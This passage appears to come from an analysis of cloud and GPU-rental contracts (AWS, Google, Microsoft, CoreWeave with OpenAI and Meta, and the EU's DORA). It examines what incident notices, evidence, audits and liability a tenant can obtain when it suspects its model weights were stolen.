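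All three definitions also require some effect on the data. If an intruder gets into a host and the provider can't tell whether they read a tenant's memory, the provider has to judge whether it owes the tenant a notice. L1TF Reloaded is an extreme example, because neither Amazon's nor Google's monitoring detected it. The sovereign cloud addendum also excludes "unsuccessful" incidents, such as port scans and failed logins, which is sensible because a large provider must see these constantly.

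None of the three notification clauses sets a deadline in hours. The 72 hours that Sharp examines is the time the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives a company responsible for personal data to inform the regulator after learning of a breach. The figure does not appear in the notification clause of Microsoft's April 2025 addendum. For its support and consulting work, Microsoft starts its notification process when it declares that a personal data breach has occurred, so any time it spends deciding whether something was a breach comes before the process starts.

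Unless the law forbids it, Microsoft and AWS both promise to notify the customer of a government order, and Microsoft also promises to provide a copy. In its sovereign cloud, AWS promises to use every legally valid means to have a ban on notification lifted. The customer would still not be told of the order while the ban lasted.

### What the tenant receives, and how long the evidence lasts

Google's list is the most useful to an investigator because the notice must describe the affected resources, which would tell the tenant which virtual machine or storage container to examine first. Google must also send further details as it learns them. Of the three, only Microsoft's notification clause explicitly requires an investigation. AWS may leave out information for reasons such as confidentiality, and it would often have such a reason when other customers share the host.

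These clauses don't entitle the tenant to the underlying evidence, such as host logs, a memory image or the names of staff who worked on the server. Most of the help the providers promise is for meeting legal duties to notify regulators and the people affected. Google goes a little further by promising "prompt and reasonable assistance" with questions about how it processes customer data, which a tenant could use to ask about a particular host. All three companies state that sending a notice is not an admission of fault.

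The contracts still help a tenant find out which records exist. Google commits to recording who passes through important doors and when, logging staff access to its systems, keeping audit records of how staff obtained their permissions, and logging the erasure of each retired disk by serial number. AWS commits to logging physical access, reviewing staff permissions at least quarterly, and documenting changes to its network. A tenant can ask for these records by name, which is harder to dismiss than a general request for help.

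A tenant that wants evidence from Google has to ask quickly. Google keeps its camera footage for up to 30 days, so a tenant that becomes suspicious more than 30 days after an incident is too late to get the footage. When a tenant deletes data and can't recover it, Google treats this as an instruction to delete its own copies as soon as practicable, and within 180 days at most. A thief who deletes logs through the tenant's account would in practice start the same process, and the deletion clause has no procedure for stopping it during an investigation.

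Evidence on a running machine may disappear even sooner. AWS's service terms let Amazon terminate or replace a customer's computing resources when hardware fails or is retired, or when Amazon has other requirements. With Capacity Blocks, the fixed-term reservations that Amazon sells for machine learning, it may also shut down the machines without notice during the last 30 minutes of a reservation. A tenant that wants the contents of GPU memory should collect them before those 30 minutes begin.

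### Inspections and security tests

Amazon's terms restrict inspection by tenants the most. Anyone who rents a virtual machine or server from its EC2 service waives "any right of physical access" to AWS's equipment. In the sovereign cloud, a tenant exercises its audit right under data protection law by instructing AWS to carry out the annual audit that AWS's outside auditors already perform. The tenant may ask for something different and may end the contract if AWS refuses, but this is little help in an investigation because the tenant would lose whatever access it had.

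Google allows customers or their auditors to carry out inspections if privacy law requires it, as European law does. The two sides first agree on the start date, scope, duration and confidentiality. Google may reject an auditor that it reasonably considers unqualified, not independent or a competitor. Customers without such a legal right can read the reports by Google's auditor, which Google calls an "independent review".

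Microsoft offers the fullest inspection. If its reports can't reasonably satisfy the customer's audit requirements under data protection law, an independent, accredited firm may examine the relevant systems, buildings and documents during business hours, but may not see other customers' data. Microsoft defines the relevant law as rules about "privacy and data security" and about personal data. The rest of the clause seems written for personal data, though a customer might argue that the definition includes a security law that protects trade secrets or model weights. Google's definition rules this argument out because it covers only laws on processing personal data.

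Google's and Microsoft's customers also agree in the contract that the provider's security is appropriate to the risk. If a customer later blames weak security, the provider will probably cite that clause.

Tenants can't make up for the missing inspection by testing the host themselves. All three companies let customers run simulated attacks on their own rented resources, in Amazon's case only for listed services, but testers must stay away from other customers' data. Microsoft also encourages attempts to break out of certain shared services, provided the tester stops and reports any success. AWS's customer agreement forbids reverse engineering its services, and AWS may immediately suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk. A tenant that suspects someone has modified the hypervisor may therefore be suspended for looking for proof. It could instead report its suspicion to the provider,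 which would then investigate its own system.

### What an assurance report shows

The best-known assurance report is SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms meant to keep its systems secure. For example, a control might require a manager to approve every employee's access to production hosts. In the more demanding version, called Type 2, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. To test the approval rule, the auditor examines how the access system is configured, interviews staff, and checks a sample of access grants for recorded approvals.

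The auditor would probably notice if staff routinely ignored the approval rule, and the report lists the tests and any failures. The customer also learns which controls the provider has, and so which records the provider should be able to produce after an incident.

However, a sample is weak evidence about any single event. Suppose staff log in to hosts 10,000 times in a year and the auditor checks 25 of these logins. If 100 of the 10,000 lacked approval, the chance that the auditor finds none of them is about 78% (0.99^25). If only one lacked approval, the chance that the auditor checks it is 0.25%. A technician who had approval to log in and then copied weights would pass this test even if the auditor checked that login. Where software enforces the approval rule for everyone, auditors can get better evidence by examining the software, but this still doesn't check whether a particular host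 was tampered with.

The reports also arrive late. AWS issues SOC 2 reports every six months, each covering 12 months, and they reach customers about six weeks after the period ends. If one period ends on 30 September, the first report to cover an incident on 1 October is the one for the period ending 31 March, which arrives in mid-May. Google promises SOC 2 reports at least once a year. Microsoft promises audits at least once a year where the relevant standard provides for them. Microsoft and Amazon each choose and pay their own auditors.

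### Logs of staff access

Google and Microsoft sell a more specific kind of evidence. Customers who enable Google's Access Transparency get a log of occasions when Google's staff accessed their content. An entry includes the resource, the action, the time, the employee's location and a reason, such as a support request from the customer. A related product, Access Approval, lets the customer refuse access in advance.

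Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's data to solve a problem on the Azure cloud must get internal approval and then the customer's permission. If the customer doesn't answer within four days, the request expires. If the customer agrees, the engineer normally gets access for eight hours. This fits the promise in Microsoft's addendum that staff have no standing access to customer data in its core online services.

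Both products have exceptions that matter to an investigator. Google's log omits access that the law forbids Google to disclose, access by employees to whom the customer gave permission, and queries that don't target a particular customer, such as calculating the average record size across many customers' data. Microsoft doesn't ask for permission through Customer Lockbox in emergencies such as a major outage, when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while repairing the platform, or when it has to answer a legal demand. A tenant can therefore learn very little about government orders from either product.

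The larger problem is that these products record only access through the official route. Their logs are good evidence about honest engineers and about careless ones who open the wrong file. An employee who found a way to read memory or copy a disk without going through the access system might leave no entry, so an empty log rules out only ordinary kinds of staff access. An entry that the tenant can't explain is reason to ask the provider about it immediately.

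### Amazon's claim about Nitro

Amazon has a "zero operator access" policy for its Nitro servers. Separate cards in these servers handle networking, storage and other outside connections, and receive the commands that create and manage virtual machines. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* lists a security chip and a small hypervisor as the other main parts. Employees maintain a server by sending commands from a limited set, and AWS states that none of these commands can give them access to customer data on the server.

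Amazon promises in section 96 of the AWS service terms that its staff have no technical means to read or copy a customer's content on a Nitro machine or on an encrypted disk volume attached to one. It also promises that it always logs staff use of the management commands. The promise that staff have no means of access is much stronger than a promise to access content only when necessary, because a single proven case of staff reading a customer's memory would break it.

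Amazon's promise in Section 96 doesn't cover unencrypted volumes, and it doesn't mention storage services, where tenants often keep a model's master files. For those files, the tenant has only the weaker promise in the customer agreement. Section 96 also doesn't give tenants a copy of the command log, which a tenant that suspected an Amazon employee would want to see first.

Amazon hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to check the claim. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (April 2023) is the German edition of NCC Group's report. According to its summary, the review covered the management commands, how Amazon develops and deploys the software behind them, and the supporting infrastructure. It also considered staff who may use the commands and staff who may not, including Nitro's developers. Including the developers was important because someone who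 can install new software on a host could in principle add a way to read memory.

NCC found no sign that an Amazon employee could obtain such access to any host. Amazon quotes this conclusion in *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, a statement republished by Global Security Mag. NCC's review is better evidence than an ordinary assurance report because specialists examined the exact claim that a worried tenant cares about, and it makes casual theft by a technician unlikely. But NCC assessed a design and its related processes in 2023, at Amazon's expense, and Amazon has presumably changed the software many times since. The review can't establish that a particular host ran the intended software on a particular night in 2026.

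### The argument over open inspection

The providers' first objection to letting tenants inspect is a serious one, that inspections would expose other tenants. Google stores many customers' data on the same systems, separates it in software and copies it between distant data centres. One tenant's data therefore has no physical location of its own, and an inspector with free access to the systems would see much of other tenants' data. Each person given such access could also steal something or learn how to.

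The second objection is that a provider has too many customers to let each of them inspect its facilities. If it had a million customers and one in a hundred asked for an inspection each year, it would have to host 10,000 inspections a year, or about 27 a day. Its security staff would spend much of their time escorting auditors, who would mostly report the same findings because the buildings and procedures are the same for every customer.

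Pooled audits, in which many customers jointly appoint one auditor, answer the second objection quite well. European banks, whose regulators require audit rights, already audit cloud providers this way. The customers choose the auditor and the questions, so the auditor depends less on the provider's goodwill. The provider also hosts one visit instead of possibly dozens. But a pooled audit takes a long time to organise, and the members' shared interest is in general controls, so it is poorly suited to finding out who logged in to one member's host on a particular day.

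An independent examiner suits that question better. The tenant and the provider would agree on a firm in advance. After an incident, the firm would be told which host and period to examine, collect the staff commands, door records and hypervisor logs from that period, and tell the tenant only what concerned the tenant. Microsoft already accepts most of this arrangement for personal data, with an outside firm, confidentiality rules and no access to other customers' information. Amazon gave NCC enough access to judge the design of Nitro. Outsiders can evidently examine these systems without endangering other customers, so the first objection supports careful limits more than refusal.

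It is even weaker for large AI tenants, which often rent whole servers. While they use such a server, its memory holds nobody else's data, although network and management logs may mention other customers. There would also be far fewer examinations, because a tenant would need some evidence of a specific incident to ask for one. The provider could require the tenant to pay, as Microsoft does now, which would discourage requests made out of curiosity or to harass a competitor. Competition is a concern because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop AI models themselves, and some of their tenants are rivals.

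An examiner would still depend on the provider's records, so a dishonest administrator who could alter every relevant log could deceive the examiner as well as the tenant. This is harder when the records come from several systems run by different teams, because the administrator would have to make the door records, the command log and the network traffic agree. Delay is probably the bigger obstacle. Microsoft and the customer must agree on scope, evidence and fees before an audit starts. Microsoft must not delay unreasonably, but camera footage or short-lived logs could be deleted during even a few weeks of negotiation. The provider would need to preserve the records on the day the tenant asked, and none of the three companies' incident clauses requires that.

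## CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires it to preserve records related to a security incident after one occurs, a promise missing from those standard terms. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work, and it has filed several customer contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare metal, while its agreement of the same name with Meta, signed in December 2023, covers rented infrastructure more generally, including containers.

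CoreWeave removed confidential parts from the public copies, including most deadlines, the liability limits and the exhibits with the detailed security rules. The remaining main text, about 17 pages for OpenAI and 14 for Meta, is enough to work out roughly what each company can demand after an incident or when it only suspects one.

### Who investigates what

OpenAI's contract separates "CoreWeave Systems", the equipment and infrastructure used to provide the service, from the "Customer Environment", which is whatever OpenAI deploys or manages on them. Section 4(c) makes CoreWeave "primarily responsible" for investigating and fixing incidents in its own systems, and gives OpenAI the same responsibility for the Customer Environment.

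This turns shared responsibility into a contractual duty. If someone tampers with a management controller and gains access to OpenAI's information, OpenAI can insist that CoreWeave investigate, and CoreWeave would breach the contract by refusing. The word "primarily" also allows OpenAI to take part in the investigation.

The division is hard to apply when nobody yet knows what happened. If an intruder takes over a management controller and uses it to read one of OpenAI's disks, the intrusion begins in CoreWeave's systems and ends in OpenAI's environment, and the main text has no procedure for deciding whose incident it is. CoreWeave also remains in charge of investigating its own systems when the suspect is one of its employees. The published text doesn't mention an outside firm for that case.

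Neither CoreWeave nor OpenAI can fully examine a server alone. Section 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing OpenAI's data except to comply with the law or an official demand, although a separate licence lets it store and move the data to run the service. CoreWeave's investigators can read door records and the management controller's log. But almost everything on a bare-metal server's disks and in its memory is OpenAI's data, so they would presumably need OpenAI's permission to look at it. OpenAI normally can't read the controller's log without CoreWeave's help.

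Because of the ban, OpenAI can prove a breach of contract with a record showing that an engineer opened one of its disks, if no official demand explains the access. OpenAI does not have to show what the engineer did with the data.

When CoreWeave receives an official demand, section 4(a) requires it to notify OpenAI in writing before complying, with no exception for secret orders. Section 6(d), which covers legal demands for confidential information, requires notice only where the law allows it. In practice, CoreWeave would obey a court's secrecy order, so OpenAI can't conclude from a lack of notice that no government obtained the weights.

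### From suspicion to incident

CoreWeave's most valuable duties are in section 4(h). Once CoreWeave discovers or is notified of a "Security Incident", it must tell OpenAI in writing without undue delay. It must then limit the harm, "cooperate fully" with OpenAI's investigation and preserve all related records and other evidence.

CoreWeave could preserve records without handing them over to OpenAI. OpenAI would argue that full cooperation includes showing it the host logs and door records, and CoreWeave might answer that some of them concern other customers. The clause doesn't list what OpenAI may see, so the two companies would have to settle this during the investigation.

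All these duties depend on the definition of a Security Incident. One has occurred when OpenAI's confidential information "has been" lost, or disclosed to or accessed by an unauthorised party. The cause doesn't matter unless OpenAI brought about the loss by breaking the contract. Unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facility connected with that information also counts. The definition of confidential information doesn't name model weights, but it includes proprietary technical material that anyone would reasonably understand to be confidential, so unreleased weights almost certainly qualify.

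| What OpenAI knows | Is it a Security Incident? |
|---|---|
| A server restarted overnight for no known reason | No |
| One of its machines sent a terabyte to an unfamiliar address | Probably, if OpenAI can show that the transfer contained confidential data |
| A stranger is offering a copy of its unreleased weights for sale | Yes, even if nobody knows how they leaked, unless OpenAI's own breach was the cause |
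| Someone broke into a subcontractor's building that holds its data | Yes, even without any sign that the intruder reached the data |
| Someone broke into CoreWeave's own building | Only if the intruder reached OpenAI's information |

The definition depends on what happened to the information, so a leaked copy is enough. If OpenAI had protected its passwords as the contract requires, even a theft using a stolen one would count, which it would not under Amazon's or Google's terms. CoreWeave would then have to preserve its network records even though nothing in its own systems had failed.

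A tenant with only a suspicion is much worse off. Reporting an unexplained restart doesn't trigger CoreWeave's duties, because CoreWeave could reply that no incident has occurred and that there is nothing to cooperate on. OpenAI could reasonably answer that nobody can tell whether the suspicion is right without the records, so a duty to preserve them that begins only after confirmation will often begin too late. It could add that the duties apply when CoreWeave "is notified of" an incident, which implies that CoreWeave doesn't have to confirm it first. But the notice still has to be about an incident as the contract defines it, and a restart isn't one. OpenAI would probably need at least some evidence that information had got out.

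Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to monitor its systems for "suspicious (questionable) activity", including attempted break-ins and unauthorised access to buildings. CoreWeave would probably be neglecting that duty if it ignored a specific observation from OpenAI, such as a restart at 3 a.m. on a particular server. However, section 4(g) does not oblige CoreWeave to tell OpenAI what it finds, unless it finds an incident.

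The high threshold does help OpenAI when it suspects someone who works at CoreWeave. OpenAI must report incidents that affect CoreWeave's service, systems or confidential information within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, even if the report could warn the suspect. But OpenAI doesn't have to report a mere suspicion, so it can quietly go through its own logs first.

OpenAI can also prepare for an incident before it suspects one. Section 2(b) lets it request new features, which CoreWeave must provide at cost plus a profit margin unless doing so is technically or commercially impracticable. If CoreWeave refuses and OpenAI disagrees, the two must meet within 10 days to look for an alternative. OpenAI could use this clause to request a continuous copy of the management controllers' logs. It would then have evidence from below its own operating system, which it could read without first establishing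 that an incident had occurred. The two companies would still have to agree on a price and sign an order.

### Deleted data and limited logs

Section 4(f) requires CoreWeave to apply a "zero retention policy" to OpenAI's data, in line with the Security Standards, which are withheld. The contract defines OpenAI's data as anything uploaded, created, modified or stored in its environment. Read literally, this definition includes an intruder's tools and any logs OpenAI left on the server, so CoreWeave would have to delete them along with the model weights.

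CoreWeave's own door records, staff logins and controller logs don't fall under this definition, so zero retention is no reason to delete them. But the published text doesn't require CoreWeave to keep them for any minimum period.

After an incident, the duty to preserve evidence could conflict with the policy of deleting data. OpenAI would argue that the specific duty overrides the general policy. But Section 13(e) ranks the exhibits above the main text, so if the Security Standards exhibit requires CoreWeave to erase a disk within a day and makes no exception for investigations, CoreWeave could argue that it had to erase the disk. The exhibit may well contain such an exception, since both companies had good reason to want one.

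CoreWeave's duty to preserve evidence may also end with the contract. Section 10(f) lists clauses that continue to apply afterwards, including the deletion policy but not the duty to preserve evidence. Other clauses also survive if it is in their nature to do so, and OpenAI could argue that this duty does, but it would be safer to copy the disks before giving up the servers.

A tenant can also write to the provider to describe its suspicion and ask it to keep specific records. In the United States, courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. This also applies to deletion under the provider's policy, so a clear letter from a lawyer might protect records before anyone has confirmed an incident.

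Ordinary maintenance can destroy evidence even when no policy calls for deleting it. According to CoreWeave's documentation from December 2026, its managed service automatically stops sending new work to a server with a detected fault, and CoreWeave then handles diagnosis, repair, replacement and returns to the manufacturer. The service also automatically restores CoreWeave's own software components if anyone changes them. Most customers want this, but a server that an intruder has tampered with may look merely faulty and could be on its way back to the manufacturer before anyone becomes suspicious. OpenAI's bare-metal service may work differently.

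Section 4(i) limits which records CoreWeave can create. CoreWeave may not compile statistics or metadata about how the service operates, except on matters such as uptime, error rates, capacity use and "security event monitoring". The permitted records must not reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. OpenAI has good reason to want this limit, because an outsider could learn a lot about how it trains its models from detailed records of its GPU use and network traffic.

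This limit leaves investigators with a poorer record. CoreWeave could probably keep a graph of total outgoing traffic as capacity data, and a terabyte sent in 13 minutes would stand out on it. It is less clear that CoreWeave could keep a permanent list of every address that OpenAI's servers contacted. CoreWeave could defend the list as security monitoring, but it might reveal confidential information about OpenAI's business. A tenant that negotiates a similar limit should keep its own connection logs, because the provider may not have them.

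### OpenAI's security tests

Under their terms, the large clouds could suspend a tenant for testing the infrastructure beneath its own system. OpenAI is in a stronger position with CoreWeave because Section 4(b) refers to its "right" to conduct security tests. These may include scanning CoreWeave's systems, trying to bypass their login checks and researching malicious software. OpenAI must take reasonable care not to cause an incident, and it can't claim compensation for an outage its tests cause.

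CoreWeave also can't suspend OpenAI's service for testing. Section 2(d) allows suspension for legal orders, agreed maintenance, events such as natural disasters, unpaid bills, or at OpenAI's own request under the Security Standards. During an investigation, OpenAI could make such a request to stop all activity on some machines while it works out what happened.

OpenAI can therefore look for evidence on suspicion alone. It could check whether its servers can reach a management controller that they shouldn't, or whether one accepts a default password. But section 3(c) forbids it to decompile CoreWeave's systems or otherwise try to derive their source code. That may rule out taking apart the controller's firmware to look for a hidden program, which an investigator would want to do after a suspected firmware attack. OpenAI could compare the firmware's fingerprint with that of the manufacturer's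 original without decompiling anything, if it could get a reliable copy.

OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the results, which are CoreWeave's confidential information. Results for parts of the systems built to OpenAI's specifications are instead confidential to both companies. OpenAI may share CoreWeave's confidential information with consultants who need it and accept the same restrictions, so it could hire a forensic firm. It could probably also use the results to enforce the contract, but it couldn't freely warn CoreWeave's other customers about a flaw that affects them all.

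This rule is reasonable because publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and promptly delivering the results to CoreWeave helps it fix the flaw. The rule works badly when the suspect works at CoreWeave, since that person may learn what OpenAI tested and found. In that case, OpenAI would do better to finish examining its own logs before it starts testing.

### Meta's contract

Meta's older contract gives it more control over what CoreWeave tells others and less help with evidence. CoreWeave may not make any statement about an incident to a third party without Meta's written approval, unless data protection law requires the statement. Section 5(b) lists the media, vendors, regulators and affected individuals as examples of third parties. If another law requires a statement, CoreWeave must promptly give Meta a copy, where that is legal.

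This lets Meta investigate without press coverage alerting the intruder, but it could also slow the technical work. If CoreWeave suspected altered firmware, it would want to ask the server's manufacturer, but because the manufacturer is a vendor, CoreWeave would apparently need Meta's approval first. If the same intruder had reached another customer, CoreWeave would have to warn that customer without revealing anything about Meta's incident. Meta would probably approve both disclosures quickly, but it has no duty to do so.

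CoreWeave's duty to inform Meta looks very broad at first. It must provide "any and all information" relating to an incident, together with the assistance that Meta needs to meet its obligations under data protection requirements. A lawyer could read this sentence in two ways:

- Meta gets all information about the incident, and separately gets help with its legal obligations. On this reading it could ask for host logs after a theft of weights.
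- Meta gets only the information and help that it needs for those obligations. A theft that involved no personal data might then entitle it to very little.

The rest of the sentence is about notifying regulators and the people affected, which supports the narrower reading. But the contract's definition of data protection requirements includes laws on "data security", so the sentence could cover model weights if a security law applied to them. Under either reading, CoreWeave must tell Meta the nature of the incident, which of its resources were affected and whom to contact for more information.

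The definition of an incident is similarly ambiguous. It covers unauthorised access to confidential information, which expressly includes everything Meta stores or creates in the service, or a breach of safeguards that amounts to a security breach under privacy and security law. CoreWeave could argue that the requirement of a security breach under those laws also applies to unauthorised access. On the more natural reading, it applies only to breached safeguards, and a theft of weights would count as an incident whether or not it qualified as a security breach under those laws.

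By contrast, section 3(d) lets CoreWeave act on a suspicion. It can access information to investigate "credible and identifiable security risks" to its network or hardware, and more generally to address fraud, security or technical problems. It must give Meta reasonable notice where the law permits. The clause is confusing because it refers to disclosing information to government bodies but also covers answering support requests. It presumably lets CoreWeave's staff look at the information themselves.

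This makes it easier for CoreWeave to find an intruder early, since it doesn't have to wait for permission to open a suspicious file. But it also makes access records weaker evidence. A record of an engineer reading OpenAI's data would be close to proof of a breach. If the engineer had read Meta's data, CoreWeave could say the work was part of a security check or a repair, and Meta would have to find out whether that was true, starting by asking about any missing notice.

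CoreWeave may also monitor how Meta uses the service and compile statistics from its logs. It owns these statistics, which must not contain Meta's data. CoreWeave may therefore have more evidence about Meta's machines than about OpenAI's, but the main text of Meta's contract doesn't require it to preserve any of this after an incident. OpenAI obtained a requirement to preserve evidence in 2025.

Meta has one useful right before an incident, which is to ask CoreWeave about its privacy and security practices. The answers can at least establish which logs exist and how long CoreWeave keeps them. If CoreWeave doesn't reasonably cooperate, Meta may restrict CoreWeave's access to Meta's data. That would be awkward because the data is on CoreWeave's machines, so Meta would probably have to encrypt it or move it elsewhere while still paying for the reserved GPUs.

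### Who pays for stolen weights

Both contracts have one liability limit for general claims and another for security failures. CoreWeave removed the amounts from the public copies, but the wording still shows which kinds of theft each limit covers.

| How the thief got the weights | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| A CoreWeave employee copied them | No limit, if this is a breach of confidentiality | Probably limited as a breach of the security section, which forbids unauthorised copying |
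| An outsider used a weakness in CoreWeave's systems | Open to dispute | Limited as a security failure |
| An outsider used the tenant's stolen password | OpenAI bears the loss, except where CoreWeave's breach of the Security Standards contributed | Meta bears the loss |

The dispute in OpenAI's case is about how to classify a breach, because section 8 sets a limit for breaches of the Security Standards but none for breaches of confidentiality. If an outsider enters through a controller that CoreWeave failed to patch, CoreWeave will call this a breach of the standards. OpenAI will call it a breach of confidentiality, citing section 6(b), which requires CoreWeave to protect confidential information from access by third parties with at least the care it gives its own most important secrets. Section 8 doesn't rule out either argument.

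Meta can't make this argument because section 9(c) of its contract specifies that breaches of the privacy and security sections don't count as breaches of confidentiality. CoreWeave cut a sentence from the public version of section 9(c), and that sentence may contain an exception for deliberate wrongdoing.

The label also determines which losses OpenAI can recover. When a competitor gets a copy of a model, most of the owner's loss is likely to be future revenue. OpenAI can claim lost revenue for a breach of confidentiality, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but not for an ordinary breach of the Security Standards. To claim it, OpenAI would have to show how the thief got in, and CoreWeave holds most of the evidence for that.

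Claims by outsiders, such as users whose conversations leaked along with the weights, follow separate rules. In another customer agreement CoreWeave filed, it covers such claims after any security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it. OpenAI's contract covers them to the extent that a breach of the Security Standards caused the incident. If the logs are gone and nobody can establish the cause, the other customer is still covered, but OpenAI can't rely on that clause. Other clauses in OpenAI's contract cover claims about CoreWeave's negligence or breach of confidentiality, but they also require some account of what CoreWeave did wrong. The cover in the main text of Meta's contract is for claims about intellectual property and contractual rights.

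### Audit rights and other large contracts

Neither contract's main text contains an audit right. OpenAI and Meta may still have one, because such rights usually appear in the kinds of documents that CoreWeave withheld. OpenAI's contract has an exhibit with "minimum security standards" and a data processing agreement. Meta's has a security exhibit, supplemental privacy requirements and a data protection addendum. Meta wrote that addendum for its suppliers, so it probably includes a right to audit them.

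The contracts also differ in whether the exhibits override the main text. In OpenAI's contract they do, so its rights could be better or worse than the published clauses suggest. In Meta's contract the main text takes priority, so an audit right in the security exhibit would still apply unless it conflicted with a published clause.

Public information about other GPU contracts is mostly commercial. IREN (2025), another company that rents out GPUs, announced a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft with Nvidia GPUs at a site in Texas. The announcement gives the price, the equipment and the delivery schedule. If Microsoft runs its own customers' work on those machines, a customer investigating a theft would depend on whatever rights Microsoft obtained from IREN.

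A tenant's spending commitments affect how hard it can press its provider for answers. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed $31.4 billion to Microsoft and can cancel only if Microsoft fails to correct a material breach. A tenant in that position can't leave on suspicion alone, because it first has to prove a breach, perhaps with the provider's own records. OpenAI and Meta are in a similar position with CoreWeave. Under the published clauses, both can terminate mainly for an uncorrected material breach or CoreWeave's insolvency. By contrast, Reuters reports that Anthropic's agreements with xAI are largely cancellable at 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can threaten to leave when it wants an answer.

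### What a small customer gets

A small company that opens an account and pays by credit card gets CoreWeave's public terms. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) require it to notify the customer "promptly and without undue delay" after it becomes aware of a data security incident, take commercially reasonable steps to limit the harm, and describe the incident as far as possible. The terms define customer data as everything the customer uploads or creates on CoreWeave's infrastructure, which includes model weights. But they don't define a "data security incident", so the customer and CoreWeave could disagree about whether, for example, the use of a stolen password is one.

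These terms don't require CoreWeave to cooperate with the customer's investigation or to keep evidence. CoreWeave may "access, read, preserve, and disclose" any information it reasonably believes necessary to deal with security problems, so it can preserve evidence if it chooses. But the customer must report unauthorised access to its account immediately and help with CoreWeave's investigation if its account was involved.

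The deletion clause works like Google's, with the same maximum of 180 days. CoreWeave's liability is limited to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. A start-up that had paid $200,000 in that period could recover at most that amount if someone stole its model, even if the model had cost far more to develop. CoreWeave can also change the terms without telling the customer.

CoreWeave's published terms give small customers one right that is absent from the main text of both large contracts. CoreWeave decides disputes about the terms in good faith, based on its system logs, monitoring reports and configuration records, and makes these available for the customer to audit on request. This provision appears in a passage about credits for downtime, and CoreWeave would surely argue that it applies only there, but the wording covers any dispute about the terms. A customer could claim that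 CoreWeave failed to report an incident promptly, and ask for the logs on that basis. The customer would need to establish only a disagreement over a clause, which is much easier than establishing an incident. CoreWeave might well refuse, but the request would take little effort.

Customers who cannot inspect a provider's systems usually rely on audit reports instead. CoreWeave has a SOC 2 Type II report for its bare-metal and managed container services, and customers can request audit reports under a confidentiality agreement, according to CoreWeave's *Trust Center*.

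Customers whose data includes personal information are entitled to somewhat more information. Under CoreWeave's *Data Processing Agreement* (2022), a customer can make reasonable requests for information about an incident as the investigation proceeds. The incident has to involve personal data, or the safeguards around it, and amount to a breach under data protection law, so a theft of weights alone wouldn't normally qualify. Without an incident, the customer can still ask for certificates, summaries of audit reports and written answers to security questions, but only once a year. A customer that has used its request on a routine questionnaire may therefore have none left if it becomes suspicious later that year.

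The agreement doesn't provide for data centre visits. But CoreWeave adopts the EU's standard contractual clauses where a transfer of personal data from Europe requires them, and they take precedence over the agreement's own text. Those clauses let the customer, or an independent auditor it appoints, audit how the provider handles the data, and the audit may include inspecting the provider's premises. A European start-up that processes its users' prompts on CoreWeave's GPUs in the United States could therefore have an inspection right that doesn't appear in the main text of OpenAI's contract.

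## Rights of access created by law: European banks and the courts

OpenAI and Meta had to negotiate their rights with CoreWeave. A European bank has less to negotiate, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) dictates part of any contract under which it rents computers. The act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It deals mainly with outages, but several of its rules would also help a bank that suspected a theft.

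### What a bank's contract must contain

Article 30 of the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets two levels of contract requirements. The first covers every contract for digital services. Each must name the countries where the provider will store and process the data, and require the provider to help the bank with any incident related to the service, free or at a price fixed in advance.

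The stronger rights apply only if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The contract must then give the bank, any outside firm it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". All three may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. The provider must cooperate fully, and no other contract or internal policy may obstruct these rights.

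Suppose a bank runs two AI models on rented GPUs, one that screens card payments for fraud and one that drafts internal memos, and someone copies the weights of both. The bank can demand an inspection for the fraud model, because its failure would disrupt payments. It can probably demand only help with the incident for the memo model, even if that model cost more to build.

The bank can inspect without first establishing that an incident has occurred. This is its main advantage over OpenAI, whose published clauses give it little when a server restarts for no known reason. The provider's duty to help with incidents is also broader than Amazon's and Google's standard duty to notify. It doesn't require a breach of the provider's own security, so it should cover a theft committed with a stolen password.

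The Act is vaguer about evidence. It doesn't define the help that a provider must give after an incident, which could mean a phone call with a technician or a full set of host logs. The right to copy covers "documentation", which might include logs but is unlikely to include a memory image. Article 30 doesn't require the provider to preserve records, whereas CoreWeave must preserve them for OpenAI. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides may agree on "alternative assurance levels". A provider would surely propose these to a bank that asked for the logs of a shared host.

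Article 28 also requires banks to decide in advance how often they will audit and which areas they will cover, which suits routine reviews. The Act doesn't forbid an extra audit after an incident, but a provider could object that it isn't on the agreed schedule. A bank would do better with a contract that allows unscheduled inspections, lists the records the bank may copy, and requires the provider to preserve those records from the day the bank asks for them.

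### Pooled audits and certificates

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets out how a bank may use these rights. The bank can send its own auditors, hire a firm, or join a pooled audit. Members of the pool may carry out the audit themselves or appoint an auditor. The pool may also run tests, including simulated attacks.

A pooled audit could help an investigation when the same intruder or flaw has affected many banks at once. The banks would want the same logs for the same period, and a provider would find it harder to refuse them together than to refuse one alone.

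Banks may also use certificates and the provider's assurance reports, but they may not rely on these alone over time. The Commission allows them only if, among other conditions:

- the report covers the systems and controls that the bank itself has identified as important;
- the report is up to date and includes tests of whether the controls work;
- the bank has a contractual right to ask for changes to the report's scope;
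- the bank keeps the right to carry out its own audits, alone or in a pool.

Before it signs, the bank also has to check that the provider agrees to terms under which on-site audits are really possible.

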